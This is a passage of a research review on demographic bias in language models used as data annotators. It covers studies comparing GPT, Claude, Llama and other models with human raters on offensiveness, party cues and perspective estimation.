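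| Black | 465 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.48 | 0.71 |

The differences between White, Asian and Black volunteers are about what the number of raters alone would produce, so they are weak evidence of a lean in GPT-4. The number of raters doesn't explain the Baltic result, however. With only 140 annotations, people from Baltic countries should have had a correlation of about 0.48, but theirs was 0.71. Volunteers rated about 18 items each on average, so the Baltic ratings may come from only about eight people, and a few unusually consistent raters could have raised the figure. GPT-4 may also really have matched Baltic and Confucian views more closely than some others.

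Researchers can avoid the problem by giving every group the same number of raters per item or by comparing the model with one person at a time, and later studies did both.

### GPT-4o and Claude against individual annotators

A model's default profile is the group whose labels it matches best when its prompt names no group. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) looked for the default profiles of GPT-4o and Claude using POPQUORN's ratings of how offensive comments are and how polite emails are. They measured the absolute difference between the model's rating and each person's rating of the same item. They then estimated how this difference varied with age, gender, race, occupation and education, while allowing for differences between individual annotators and between items. With this approach, a group's small size makes its result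 less certain but doesn't systematically raise or lower it.

Both models' ratings were further from those of Black annotators than from those of White annotators, by about 0.2 points on the five-point scale for offensiveness and 0.15 for politeness. For offensiveness, the distance grew by about 0.01 points with each year of annotator age, or roughly 0.4 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old. Gender and occupation made no detectable difference.

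The models' politeness ratings were also 0.34 to 0.57 points further from those of people without a high school diploma than from those of people with more education. Only 76 of the 11,151 politeness ratings from people came from those without a diploma, so a few individuals could account for much of this result.

Schäfer and colleagues concluded that neither model had one clear default persona. The demographic categories they used explained little of the variation in distance, which fits the earlier finding that people in the same group often disagree.

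A model's ratings can be further from one group's members than another's simply because the members of the first group disagree more with each other. If four people all rate an email 3 and four others rate it 1, 1, 5 and 5, both groups average 3. A model that rates it 3 matches everyone in the first group but is 2 points away from everyone in the second. Comparing the full distributions of ratings helps to distinguish this disagreement from a model's lean toward or away from a group.

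### Default profiles in 23 open models

Occhipinti and colleagues made that comparison for 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The models came from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral, OLMo and Qwen families, and 11 were base models. The researchers used 43,402 judgements by 971 people, who rated how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite emails were and how intimate tweets were. For each text, they recorded the probability that each model gave to each of the five answers and calculated *s* against each group's ratings.

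When the prompt named no group, the models generally matched White and college-educated annotators best. The average gap in *s* between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. The largest possible distance on a five-point scale is 4, so a gap of 0.089 is an extra distance of 0.36, equivalent to moving over a third of the ratings one point further from Black annotators' judgements. For the instruction-tuned models, the equivalent is just under a fifth of the ratings.

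Occhipinti and colleagues tested the effect of group size by keeping one randomly chosen rating per group for each text and recalculating, over 20 random draws. The base models' gaps shrank a great deal, and some reversed, because most of them came from differences in the number of annotators. The tuned models' racial gaps also shrank, but every tuned model still matched White annotators best. The researchers therefore draw conclusions from the order of the groups and not from the size of the gaps. Their results don't establish that instruction tuning halves the bias.

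A second check tested only whether the model's most likely answer matched the group's most common one. Base models spread their probability over nearly the whole scale, while tuned models usually put most of it on one or two answers, and this difference can affect *s*. The order of the racial groups in the tuned models also held under this check.

The other parts of the default profile are less settled. None of the models had a gender default, with average gaps between men and women below 0.01. Base models were generally closest to the oldest annotators, and most tuned models to the youngest. The results for education and race also changed with the task:

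| Task | Closest education group, 12 tuned models | Tuned models closer to White than to Black annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | College degree in all 12 | 12 |
| Intimacy | Evenly split | 12 |
| Offensiveness | High school or less in 9 | 9 |

Averaged over the three tasks, the models' ratings are closest to those of college-educated annotators. This is also true of how these models rate emails, but when a forum uses a model to find offensive comments, the closest education group is more likely to be people who stopped at high school. The racial gap was also smallest on offensiveness, at 0.023. On politeness, half of the tuned models matched Asian annotators better than White ones.

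A default profile also shows only which groups a model matches better than others. The tuned models matched people better overall than the base models did, by 0.077 on average, so a tuned model that leans toward White annotators may still match Black annotators better than a base model does. Naming a group in the prompt also changes how well the model matches people, but doesn't always improve its match with that group.

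### Difficult comments and severe annotators

Studies of default profiles have often contradicted one another. Sun and colleagues found that models matched women's judgements better than men's on POPQUORN, while Schäfer and colleagues found no gender effect on the same dataset. To see which results hold up, Alipour, Sen and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on five datasets on offensive language and hate speech, with about 220,000 annotations in total (*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, 2024).

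They first correlated the models' ratings with each group's averages. Both models were closer to women in four datasets and to men in the fifth. They were closer to White than to Hispanic annotators in two of the three datasets that included both, and closer to Hispanic annotators in the third. The only difference that held in all five datasets was that the models matched White annotators better than Black ones. On its own, this consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because White annotators outnumbered Black ones in every dataset, and having more raters would raise a group's correlation with the models.

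The second part of the study avoids this problem, because it asks whether a model chose exactly the same label as each individual annotator. Alipour and colleagues first tried to predict these matches from gender, ethnicity and the dataset. This explained very little, with a pseudo-R² of 0.015 (a measure of how well a model predicts yes-or-no outcomes, where 0 means no better than always guessing the overall rate). They then added several other factors:

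- The difficulty of a comment, measured by how widely its labels were spread. Models matched annotators less often on difficult comments.
- An annotator's sensitivity, measured by how offensive they found a comment compared with others who rated it. Models matched sensitive annotators more often.
- How closely an annotator agreed with others of the same gender or ethnicity. Models matched people more often when they were typical of their group.
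- The label that the annotator gave, to allow for the models' general tendency to call things offensive.

These additions raised the pseudo-R² to 0.213. The label has the largest coefficient in the analysis, so the increase is not due to difficulty and sensitivity alone. Part of the effect of difficulty is arithmetic, because when five people split three to two, a model can match at most three of them, whichever way it leans.

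Differences in annotators' sensitivity can make a model appear to share one group's judgements. Ruth, the annotator who gives nearly everything a high score, will often agree with a model that tends to rate comments as offensive. If a dataset happens to include several women like Ruth, the model will appear to share women's judgements. In another dataset the severe annotators may be men, and the model will appear to share men's judgements, even though its tendency to rate comments as offensive has not changed.

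After the adjustments, the odds that a model matched a Black annotator's label were still about 11% lower than for a White annotator. The result for gender depended on the method. Group averages put women closer to the models in four of the five datasets, but men were slightly closer in the adjusted analysis. The distances that Schäfer and colleagues measured and the equal-numbers check by Occhipinti and colleagues also support the racial gap, making it the best-supported part of the default profile. However, the gap is small, and race poorly predicts whether a model will agree with a particular person.

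### The Ghost Annotator

The nearest group can also depend on the model. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) compared four small models from the Llama and Qwen families with annotators from several world regions. For the comments on which a model chose a label that no human annotator had chosen, they calculated mismatch scores, which measure how far the human labels departed from the model's prediction. They summarised these scores in three numbers, called the "ghost annotator". They then built a similar three-number profile for every annotator and found the quarter whose profiles were closest to the model's.

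If a model had no preference, about 25% of each group would fall in that closest quarter. On a dataset of offensive comments with about 32 annotators per comment, each model had a different nearest group:

| Model | Nearest group, and its share in the closest quarter | Furthest group, and its share |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Women aged 30–50 from Oceania, 35% | Men aged 18–30 from Latin America, 20% |
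| Llama 3.2 1B | Men aged 30–50 from the Indian region, 34% | Men aged 18–30 from sub-Saharan Africa, 13% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Men aged 18–30 from the Arab region, 29% | Women aged 18–30 from the Indian region, 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Women aged 18–30 from the Indian region, 32% | Men aged 18–30 from sub-Saharan Africa, 18% |

Of the groups compared, young women from the Indian region had the judgements least like one Qwen model's and most like another's. A default profile found in one model therefore can't be assumed to hold for another, even one from the same company.

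Lai and colleagues put more weight on another result. When they built the models' profiles from three other datasets, all four models were closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from young men from sub-Saharan Africa. They argue that this agreement points to a shared bias from the models' training text.

The evidence for that is weak. About 22% of the young men from sub-Saharan Africa fell in the closest quarter, instead of the expected 25%, but in a group of 169, chance alone typically moves the share by about 3 percentage points. The figures were also almost identical for every model and dataset. Shared training text could cause this, but so could the method, since a summary of three numbers may be too coarse to distinguish the models. The profiles also use only labels that no human gave, so they describe the models' least typical outputs.

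### Opinions across Europe

Survey questions can show whether models' answers also most resemble those of the same groups outside annotation tasks. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) put questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In 2023 and 2024, 50,116 people from 30 countries had answered these questions about their values and opinions. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the study used its most common answer.

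The researchers scored each respondent separately. For every question, they divided the distance between the person's answer and the model's by the number of possible answers and subtracted the result from 1. They then averaged the results over the questions. A group's score is the average of its members' scores, so small groups are at no systematic disadvantage.

People with more education, higher incomes and fewer money worries gave answers closer to the models'. The gap between those who felt most and least comfortable on their household income was 0.039, or about a fifth of a step on a five-point question. Protestants were closer than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians by about 0.05, and women were closer than men by just under 0.01. The largest gap was between countries, with respondents in Sweden 0.09 closer to the models than those in Bulgaria.

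Differences in the proportions of graduates, wealthy people or religious believers seem to explain little of why the models' answers resemble Swedes' more than Bulgarians'. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of the characteristics they had recorded, the differences between countries barely changed. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in people's scores, depending on the model. Adding personal characteristics raised this to between 28% and 43%.

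These percentages are much higher than any in the annotation studies, partly because each person's score averages dozens of answers, which removes much of the noise in a single rating. They also depend on the questions used. For most of the models, country explained much less when the researchers used only the 21 questions about personal values, such as how much a person is like someone described in a short sketch.

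The models' overall scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, a wider spread than the gap between any two groups. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, but it also tended to choose the middle of the scale. Middle answers are never far from anyone's answer, so choosing them often can raise a model's score with every group without making it better at reproducing what a particular group thinks.

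## People and models compared on the same labelling tasks

A model whose labels are closest to White annotators' could be either less or more biased than those annotators. To find out which, researchers have to give people and models the same task and measure the bias of both the same way.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

For a fair comparison, people and models need the same instructions and the same items, since some texts are much harder to label than others. If the people trained for a week with a long guide and the model got one sentence, a gap between their results may only show that the guide helps.

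The comparison also needs a baseline for how often people agree with one another on the same comments. A model that agrees with people on 75% of comments does poorly if people agree with each other on 95%, but it does as well as people do if they agree on 75%.

The hardest condition for a fair comparison to meet is having a standard other than the human labels. Suppose the guidelines say that pet names in an argument are offensive, and 20 of 100 comments contain one. Two annotators forget the rule on the same 15 of these comments, while a model applies it every time. The annotators agree with each other on all 100 comments, and the model agrees with them on only 85. A researcher who treats the human labels as correct will record 15 errors by the model, even though it followed the guidelines and the annotators did not.

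Agreement rates can also hide a bias in the model. Suppose two people and a model label another 100 comments, and any two of the three agree on 80. Each person flags 30 comments as offensive, but only 20 of these are the same, so they disagree about 20 comments and neither is stricter overall. The model flags everything that either person flagged and 10 more, which makes 50. It also disagrees with each person about 20 comments, but it is the stricter one every time. If a forum that removes flagged comments replaced one of these people with the model, it would remove 20 more in every 100, although the agreement rate would stay at 80%.

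### Party names on political statements

Researchers can test for bias without knowing the correct label by changing something that should not affect the label and checking whether annotators label the text differently. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, did this with ten annotators and 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They removed anything that identified the party, then inserted one of four party names or none. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might begin "We Greens" in one version and "We Social Democrats" in another. The annotators labelled each statement as positive or negative about immigration and multiculturalism, or as neutral or unclear. Because the names were assigned at random, a consistent difference in labels between versions must come from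 the names.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B the same statements and instructions that human annotators had received in the original experiment. Each person had seen only one of the five versions of each statement, but each model labelled all five, each in a fresh conversation. The researchers repeated this ten times and kept the most common label.

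The table shows how much each party name shifted the log-odds of a more positive label, compared with naming no party. A shift of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Party named | Ten people | Four models |
|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | +1.06 | +2.19 |
| Social Democrats, SPÖ (centre-left) | 0.00 | +1.03 |
| People's Party, ÖVP (centre-right) | −0.09 | −0.37 |
| Freedom Party, FPÖ (radical right) | −0.80 | −2.77 |

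People's labels shifted detectably only for the Greens and the FPÖ, while the models' shifted for all four parties. (The original paper's abstract seems to give the FPÖ effect the other way round, but the reanalysed data show that the name made people's labels more negative.)

Naming the Greens made people 22 percentage points more likely to label a statement positive. For the models, Vallejo Vera and Driggers give two figures, 45.6 and 13.9 points, both of which follow from their coefficients. The 45.6-point figure is for a statement of average content, which the models would label positive with a probability of 0.14 if it named no party and 0.60 if it named the Greens. The 13.9-point figure comes from an analysis that ignores what each statement says. It approximates the change over all 200 statements, many of which are so plainly for or against immigration that no party name would change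 the label.

The human figure of 22 should be compared with 45.6, because both come from the same kind of analysis, but the comparison probably exaggerates how much more the models relied on the party names. The coefficients measure a shift relative to how inconsistent the labelling is, so if a name influenced a consistent annotator and an inconsistent one equally, the consistent one would get the larger coefficient. Ten people differ from one another, whereas each model's label is the most common of ten similar runs, with randomness set to its minimum.

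The result for centre parties is less certain than the table suggests. The human estimates have a margin of error of about ±0.39. If we shrink the models' effects until their Greens effect equals the human one, their SPÖ effect becomes 0.50, which fits the human data poorly, and their ÖVP effect becomes −0.18, which is consistent with the human data. If we match the FPÖ effects instead, the models' SPÖ effect becomes 0.30, which is also consistent with the human data. People may therefore react to centre parties as models do, but too weakly to detect with ten annotators.

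The published version, *LLMs as annotators* (2025), shows more clearly how party names shift models' labels differently from people's. Of the statements GPT-4o labelled neutral with no party named, 18% became positive when attributed to the SPÖ and none became negative. People's neutral labels became positive and negative at similar rates. Some of those changes reflect disagreement between annotators, since different people saw different versions. Changes in both directions largely cancel out when labels are averaged, but GPT-4o's shift towards positive labels still affects the average.

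Naming the ÖVP made labels more negative for three of the four models, but not for GPT-3.5. When the FPÖ was named, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were 26.8 and 24.9 points more likely than people to label a statement negative. Both models also labelled more statements negative than people did when no party was named, so the party's name doesn't account for the whole gap.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers think the models learned from their training text which positions usually go with which party. When they added the same party names to 200 statements from parliamentary debates and press releases, mostly on less divisive subjects, they found no consistent difference between parties, which supports this explanation. On immigration, telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect. Nobody gave the human annotators that instruction, so we don't know whether people would have done better.

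A party's name can be a relevant cue. The researchers' example is a sentence about taking care of "the situation with the immigrants", which could be a promise of either help or deportations. The speaker's party is good evidence of which one the speaker meant. But the annotators were asked what "this statement" conveys, so the same sentence should get the same label whoever says it.

All four models are now old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat on newer ones. The closest later work concerns other cues. An experiment by Germani and Spitale, published in November 2025 and described in the University of Zurich's *LLM judgement*, found that information about a text's source systematically biased models' assessments of it. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) estimates how much an article's tone towards its topic affects whether annotators see it as left- or right-wing.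 The effect was regularly larger in models' labels than in human experts', and extra training on the task often brought it closer to the human level. This evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment's, and because Llama 3.3 70B supplied both the tone ratings and some of the ideology labels, its mistakes about tone could have inflated the effect in its own labels.

### Annotators and the targets of hate speech

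Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, studied how labels depend on who is judging and whom a post attacks. They used 135,556 labels of "hate", "not hate" or "maybe" that 8,472 people had given to 39,565 posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. For each pairing of an annotator group with a target group, such as men judging posts about gay people, they compared the annotator group's labels with everyone else's labels on the same posts.

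Two of their measures separate how often annotators disagree from whether the disagreement runs in one direction. If "over" counts the cases where the group gave the more severe label and "under" those where it gave the milder one, then

prevalence = (over + under) / all comparisons

intensity = (over − under) / (over + under)

In the example of 100 comments, prevalence is 0.2 for every pair. Intensity is 0 between the two people and 1 between the model and either person, so it shows the model's lean, which could not be seen from the agreement rate.

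Human annotators showed a detectable difference in 900 of the 1,950 pairings. Older annotators generally labelled more posts as hateful than younger ones did. Men labelled fewer posts as hateful than others did overall, but more when the target was gay people (intensity 0.74). Transgender women were stricter than others about attacks on gay, lesbian and bisexual people, and atheists were more lenient about attacks on people with impaired hearing or sight. Of the 29 groups the researchers could test, ten were stricter than outsiders about hate against their own group, six were more lenient, and the other 13 showed no detectable difference.

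Many groups often disagreed with everyone else but had an intensity near zero, so Giorgi and colleagues stress that low agreement need not mean bias. The count of 900 is probably too high as a measure of group differences. Each person gave about 17 labels, so a few severe annotators could have distorted a small group's results, as in the first analysis of POPQUORN. The pairings also overlap, because one person may count as a man, an atheist and a young adult.

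The researchers then had a language model, Solar, label the same posts. For each human label, the prompt described that annotator's age, gender, religion and other attributes, and told the model to answer as a person with those attributes. Solar's labels differed detectably in only 65 of the 1,950 pairings, but some of those differences were strong. When answering as a Christian, Solar under-reported hate against bisexual people compared with its other personas (intensity −0.84), and when answering as a straight person, it under-reported hate against men (−0.91).

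These differences did not follow the human pattern. In the 36 pairings where both people and Solar showed a detectable difference, the correlation between their intensities was −0.105. With only 36 pairings, a weak match could go undetected, but a strong one probably would not. For the other three models tested, the correlations were between −0.137 and 0.108. Prevalence had a moderate correlation of 0.49, so people and Solar tended to disagree among themselves about similar pairings, but not in the same direction.

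The low count of 65, against 900, shows that the descriptions of annotators had little effect on Solar's labels. It doesn't show that the model was less biased, because the study compares Solar's personas with one another and so doesn't measure a lean that they all share. For example, a program that labelled every post "not hate" would score 0 out of 1,950. When the prompt described nobody, Solar's labels matched the human labels 66% of the time.

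### Fourteen political science studies

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* meets more of the conditions for a fair comparison and uses recent models. The researchers took 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies and asked one yes-or-no question per study, such as whether a text was about taxes or used moral rhetoric. The annotators were three doctoral students, who also wrote the paper, and 13 models ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. All of them used the same codebooks (political scientists' term for annotation guidelines). The students did not discuss difficult cases, because that would have given them information the models lacked.

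The table gives the average agreement as Krippendorff's alpha. It leaves out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse.

| | Seven tasks where people agreed more | Seven tasks where people agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| People with one another | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Models with people | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

Most recent models therefore agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other, and slightly better on the harder tasks.

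The models also had more trouble with texts that the students disagreed on. The researchers set aside one student's label, checked whether the other two students agreed, and compared the models' labels with the one set aside. In the tasks with higher human agreement, models matched that label on 89% of texts when the other two students agreed and on 66% when they didn't. The figures for the other tasks were 81% and 65%. When two students disagree on a yes-or-no question, the third student's label decides the majority, so models sided with the majority on about two-thirds of those texts.

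As a rough estimate from these averages, most disagreements between models and people were over texts that also split the students. In the tasks with higher agreement, the students split on about a fifth of the texts, and those texts account for roughly 60% of the disagreements between models and people. In the other tasks, the students split on just over a third of the texts, which account for about 70%. Some of these disagreements are unavoidable, because no label can match all three people when they disagree with each other.

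The remaining texts, where all three students gave the same label, are more informative about the models. In the tasks with higher agreement, the models differed from the students on about 7% of these texts. If each model had done so independently, two models picked at random would have given different labels to about 12% of the texts. They gave different labels to about 8%, so the models tended to differ from the students on the same texts. This may be because the models leaned the same way or because the students made the same mistake.

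To test the effect of instructions, the researchers rewrote the codebook for one task, which asked whether officials were discussing an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models' agreement with the students reached 0.54 to 0.64. The students had helped write the new rules and had already seen the texts, which may explain some of their improvement but can't explain the models', so unclear instructions must have caused much of the original disagreement. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

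The study also recruited 165 crowd workers, who each labelled 20 texts from one task, half of them texts on which the models agreed most and half texts on which they agreed least. The workers also disagreed more about the texts that divided the students or the models, but they agreed with the students much less than the models did. A researcher who wants labels like the students' would therefore do better to use a recent model than a crowd worker. The lower agreement doesn't show that the crowd workers were more biased, because their labels were compared only with the students'. The workers may have read less carefully or understood the rules differently from three doctoral students at the same university.

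The paper concludes that people and models are "observationally equivalent" as annotators, but its evidence is about how often they agree and on which texts. A model could match or beat the human baseline for agreement and still be stricter than every person on the panel. In the example of 100 comments, alpha is 0.53 between the two people, who flag 30 comments each, and 0.59 between either of them and the model, which flags 50. Flagging more comments raises the model's alpha because alpha corrects for chance, and chance disagreement is more common when the labels are closer to an even split.

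The researchers suggest marking every text for which another label would be defensible, then calculating the result twice, once with all of those texts labelled "no" and once with all of them labelled "yes". This would at least show how much the result depends on the uncertain texts. In the example, the two people and the model all flag the same 20 comments and disagree about 30 others. If all 30 are open to dispute, the share of offensive comments lies between 20% and 50%. The figures from both people and the model fall within that range, and only a clearer rule about what counts as offensive could narrow it.

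### News, Bangla comments and TED talks

*Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a study of news about Israel and Palestine, seems to contradict the finding of equal agreement. Three researchers labelled headlines and Facebook posts as unbiased, as biased against one side or the other, or as one of four other categories. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (which, like alpha, corrects for chance), was between 0.65 and 0.68. GPT-5's agreement with their final labels was only 0.34. It often labelled posts "unbiased" when they belonged to the less common or less clear categories.

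However, the researchers worked from a detailed guide and met every week to settle difficult cases, while GPT-5 got only the category names, without definitions. Banik and colleagues also tested GPT-5 with the guide, and agreement did not improve. But most of the posts in that test were unbiased or unclear, and kappa was below 0.1 with or without the guide, so the test is weak evidence.

The guide counts a headline about a "Hamas Terrorist Attack" as biased against Palestine because it uses "terrorist" without describing Palestinian grievances. That judgement is contested, and many readers would call the headline neutral. GPT-5 was not told about this rule, so if it agreed with those readers, its answer would be marked wrong. Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2025), in *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, likewise found that models' accuracy at identifying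 political stances depended mainly on the dataset and fell when the target of a statement was ambiguous.

Most of this evidence comes from English and German, but *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 Bangla comments, with six labels including "offensive", "harmful" and "violence". The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o1, all of which are now old. The researchers told each model it was an annotator with a certain identity, then changed the identity and checked whether the label changed. Switching between "journalist" and "not journalist" changed 31% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels, while switching between "female" and "not female" changed under 1% of Qwen 2.5 7B's. Larger models were not reliably more accurate or more consistent across identities.

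Hasan and colleagues count any such change as bias, whereas Giorgi and colleagues treated the lack of change in Solar's labels as a failure to reproduce human differences. The same behaviour can therefore count for or against a model, depending on whether researchers want one consistent standard or an imitation of many people. Neither test compares the model's bias with a person's, since nobody can switch a human annotator between being a journalist and not being one.

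In the Bangla study, three graduate students chose the gold labels by majority vote, and another 55 people labelled 100 comments to help the researchers decide what score a "human-like" model should reach. No model reached it, but the paper doesn't report how well the people agreed with one another, so readers can't tell how far the models fell below the human baseline. The models became more accurate when the researchers removed labels that overlapped with others, especially "offensive". As with the rewritten codebook, some of what had looked like annotator error came from unclear categories.

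Imamovic and colleagues had linguistics students classify sentences from TED talks, and gave three models the same task. They used a senior linguist's labels as the standard. The table gives the average alpha for each category.

| Category | Students with one another | Students and the linguist together | Three models, each with the linguist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.37 to 0.47 |
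| Judgement of behaviour | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.23 to 0.33 |
| Assessment of a thing | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 to 0.33 |

The models were closer to the linguist than the students were in every category, though agreement was low throughout. The choice of prompt gave the models some help, because the researchers tried three on sentences left out of the comparison and kept the one whose results best matched the linguist's labels. The students' training included no comparable adjustment to the linguist's way of labelling. The linguist is also only one person, and Imamovic and colleagues accept that several answers may be reasonable in this task. For example, one student read "I think it's been a weird 100 years" as an assessment of a thing, and another read it as a judgement of behaviour. The researchers prefer the first reading but admit there is a case for the second.

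Students and models both had the most trouble with judgements of behaviour, which the models often labelled as emotion. The models found 84% to 90% of the sentences that the linguist had labelled as emotion, but only 16% to 22% of those labelled as judgements. A researcher who used these models to study TED talks would conclude that speakers express their feelings more often, and judge other people less often, than the linguist's labels show.

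## Asking a model to judge as a member of a group

Suppose a forum's moderators want to know how women would judge the comment "Calm down, love, it's only a game". They could ask a language model what percentage of women would find it offensive. This is perspective-taking, or estimating how a group would judge an item. They could instead tell the model that it is a woman and ask how offensive the comment is. This is demographic prompting, or telling a model to answer as a person with a stated gender, age, race or education.

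Neither prompt requires the model to have a perspective of its own. A pollster can predict how farmers will vote without being a farmer, and an actor can play a convincing farmer while getting farmers' opinions wrong. An estimate is good if it is close to the real percentage, while an imitation has to be judged over many answers because women disagree with one another. If 30% of women would object to the comment, a model imitating women should object about 30 times in 100.

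### Perspective-taking as estimation

In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) treat perspective-taking as a statistical problem. The target is the group's mean judgement, which for a yes-or-no question is the share of the group that would say yes. People and models can both estimate this share, and their error is the average squared distance between their estimates and the true value. If we average *k* estimates of the same item,

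error = b² + cV + (1 − c)V/k

Here *b* is the bias, or how far the average estimate is from the truth. The variance, *V*, measures how widely individual estimates scatter around their average. The correlation, *c*, measures how strongly different estimators' deviations move together, for instance because they all read the same news. Collecting more estimates shrinks only the last term.

The formula also covers direct labels, where members of the group give their own judgement. If the project picks them at random, *b* and *c* are both zero and the error is V/k.

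Amin and colleagues used 120 online comments, each rated for toxicity by at least 50 women and at least 50 men. They treated the share of a group that called a comment "toxic" or "very toxic" as the true value. Separate participants and a range of models then estimated these shares without seeing the ratings. The researchers added non-binary people as a third group, but only about 15 of them rated each comment.

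A single estimate of a group's judgements from any of three GPT models had a lower error than a single person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group. People's estimates varied more and tended to be too low, while some models' estimates were too high. For women's judgements, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's direct labels.

Among people, errors were especially large when women estimated men's judgements, while the models' errors were similar for both groups. Amin and colleagues suggest that outsiders think mostly of the group members they know and project their own standards onto them, and that these two mistakes push estimates in the same direction. Two such mistakes of 10 percentage points each produce a squared error of 0.04, compared with 0.02 if each is squared separately and the results are added. The study didn't measure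 the two mistakes separately, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

### A lower error with a constant bias

Suppose 30% of women would flag "Calm down, love" as offensive. A woman who flags it gives a label of 1, which is 0.7 away from the true share, and one who doesn't gives a label of 0, which is 0.3 away. The average squared error of one label is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, even though every woman has reported her own opinion correctly. Averaging *k* labels reduces the expected squared error to 0.21/*k*.

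Now suppose a model's estimates average 50%, so its bias is 0.20, and their variance between runs is 0.01. Its error is 0.20² + 0.01 = 0.05.

| Estimate | Error |
|---|---|
| One woman's label | 0.21 |
| Four women's labels | 0.0525 |
| One run of the model | 0.05 |
| Five women's labels | 0.042 |
| Ten independent runs of the model | 0.041 |
| Six women's labels | 0.035 |

A single run of the model is more accurate than the average of four women's labels but less accurate than the average of five. Averaging more runs barely helps, because even a million runs would leave the squared bias of 0.04, so the average of six women's labels is more accurate than any number of runs.

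The model can lead to worse decisions than four women's labels even when its error is lower. Suppose the forum hides comments that at least 40% of women would flag. This comment should stay up, because only 30% would flag it. With four labels, the forum would hide it if two or more women flagged it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.7⁴ − 4 × 0.3 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.35. If the model's estimates follow a bell curve around 50%, the forum would hide it about 84% of the time. The women's errors also tend to cancel out across comments. Over 1,000 comments like this one, the four-label estimates would average within about a point of 30%, while the model's would average 50%.

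Mehrotra and colleagues found a bias of this kind in GPT-5.2. They told the model each annotator's demographics, had it rate the offensiveness of Reddit comments, and used the ratings to estimate the average rating in each of three age groups. The estimates were off by about 20 percentage points on average, almost the same as when the prompt didn't describe the annotator. The confidence intervals should nearly always have contained the true average, but they did so only 13% of the time, because a large set of consistent ratings produces a narrow interval even when the estimate is wrong. The same method worked much better for politeness, with an average error of 7 points.

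The remedy is to collect some human ratings, measure how far the model's ratings of the same items differ from them, and adjust the model's average by that amount. With 200 human ratings chosen at random, the average error for offensiveness fell to about 4 points. Choosing more raters from the groups for which the model was least accurate gave an average error of 6 points. Both methods reduced the error for people aged 50 and over from 28 points to between 5 and 6, with the second method doing slightly better.

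### Where people keep the advantage

Models' estimates generally get worse as the group gets narrower or less common. Amin and colleagues tested this on DICES, the dataset of chatbot conversations that more than 100 people rated for safety. In all 16 models, the error was larger for college-educated women than for college-educated people overall, and larger still for college-educated Black or Latino women. Errors were also generally larger for Black raters than for White ones. But several models estimated the judgements of young men with no more than a high school education better than those of young people in general. Some of the differences in error between groups may come from noise in small groups' averages, which would raise even a perfect estimator's error.

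A model can have a low error without predicting how groups differ. If men and women agree about most comments, it can do well by estimating how toxic a comment seems to people in general and giving that figure for every group. Amin and colleagues therefore also subtracted one group's true share from another's for each comment, did the same with the estimates, and correlated the two sets of differences.

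| Groups compared | People estimating their own group | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.27 | Up to 0.34 |
| Men and non-binary people | 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.08 for three reasoning models |
| Women and non-binary people | 0.08 | None clearly above zero |

People and the best models were about equally good at predicting where men and women would differ, though neither did very well. People were better than most models at predicting differences between men and non-binary people, and only GPT-5.1 with little or moderate reasoning came close. With about 15 non-binary raters per comment, a share of 30% would typically be off by 12 points by chance. This noise lowers everyone's correlations, so it doesn't explain people's advantage. The evidence for that advantage is only moderate, because the researchers compared people with 19 models and the clearest differences had p-values of 0.02 to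 0.03.

Telling a model to reason step by step can make its estimates worse. In one case, Qwen3 32B had to estimate what percentage of non-binary people would call a comment containing "MEN ARE TRASH" toxic. It reasoned that the comment was aimed at men, so "non-binary people aren't the target here", and answered 42%. The true figure was 89%. Amin and colleagues call this criterion drift, because the model applies a definition of toxicity instead of estimating how people react.

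In the cases examined, reasoning lowered the estimates. This made Qwen3 8B more accurate, because its estimates had averaged 79% when the true average was 63%. It made Qwen3 32B less accurate, because its average of 61% was already slightly too low. This explanation is based on a preliminary reading of the models' written reasoning, which may not fully reflect how they arrived at their numbers.

### Telling a model who it is

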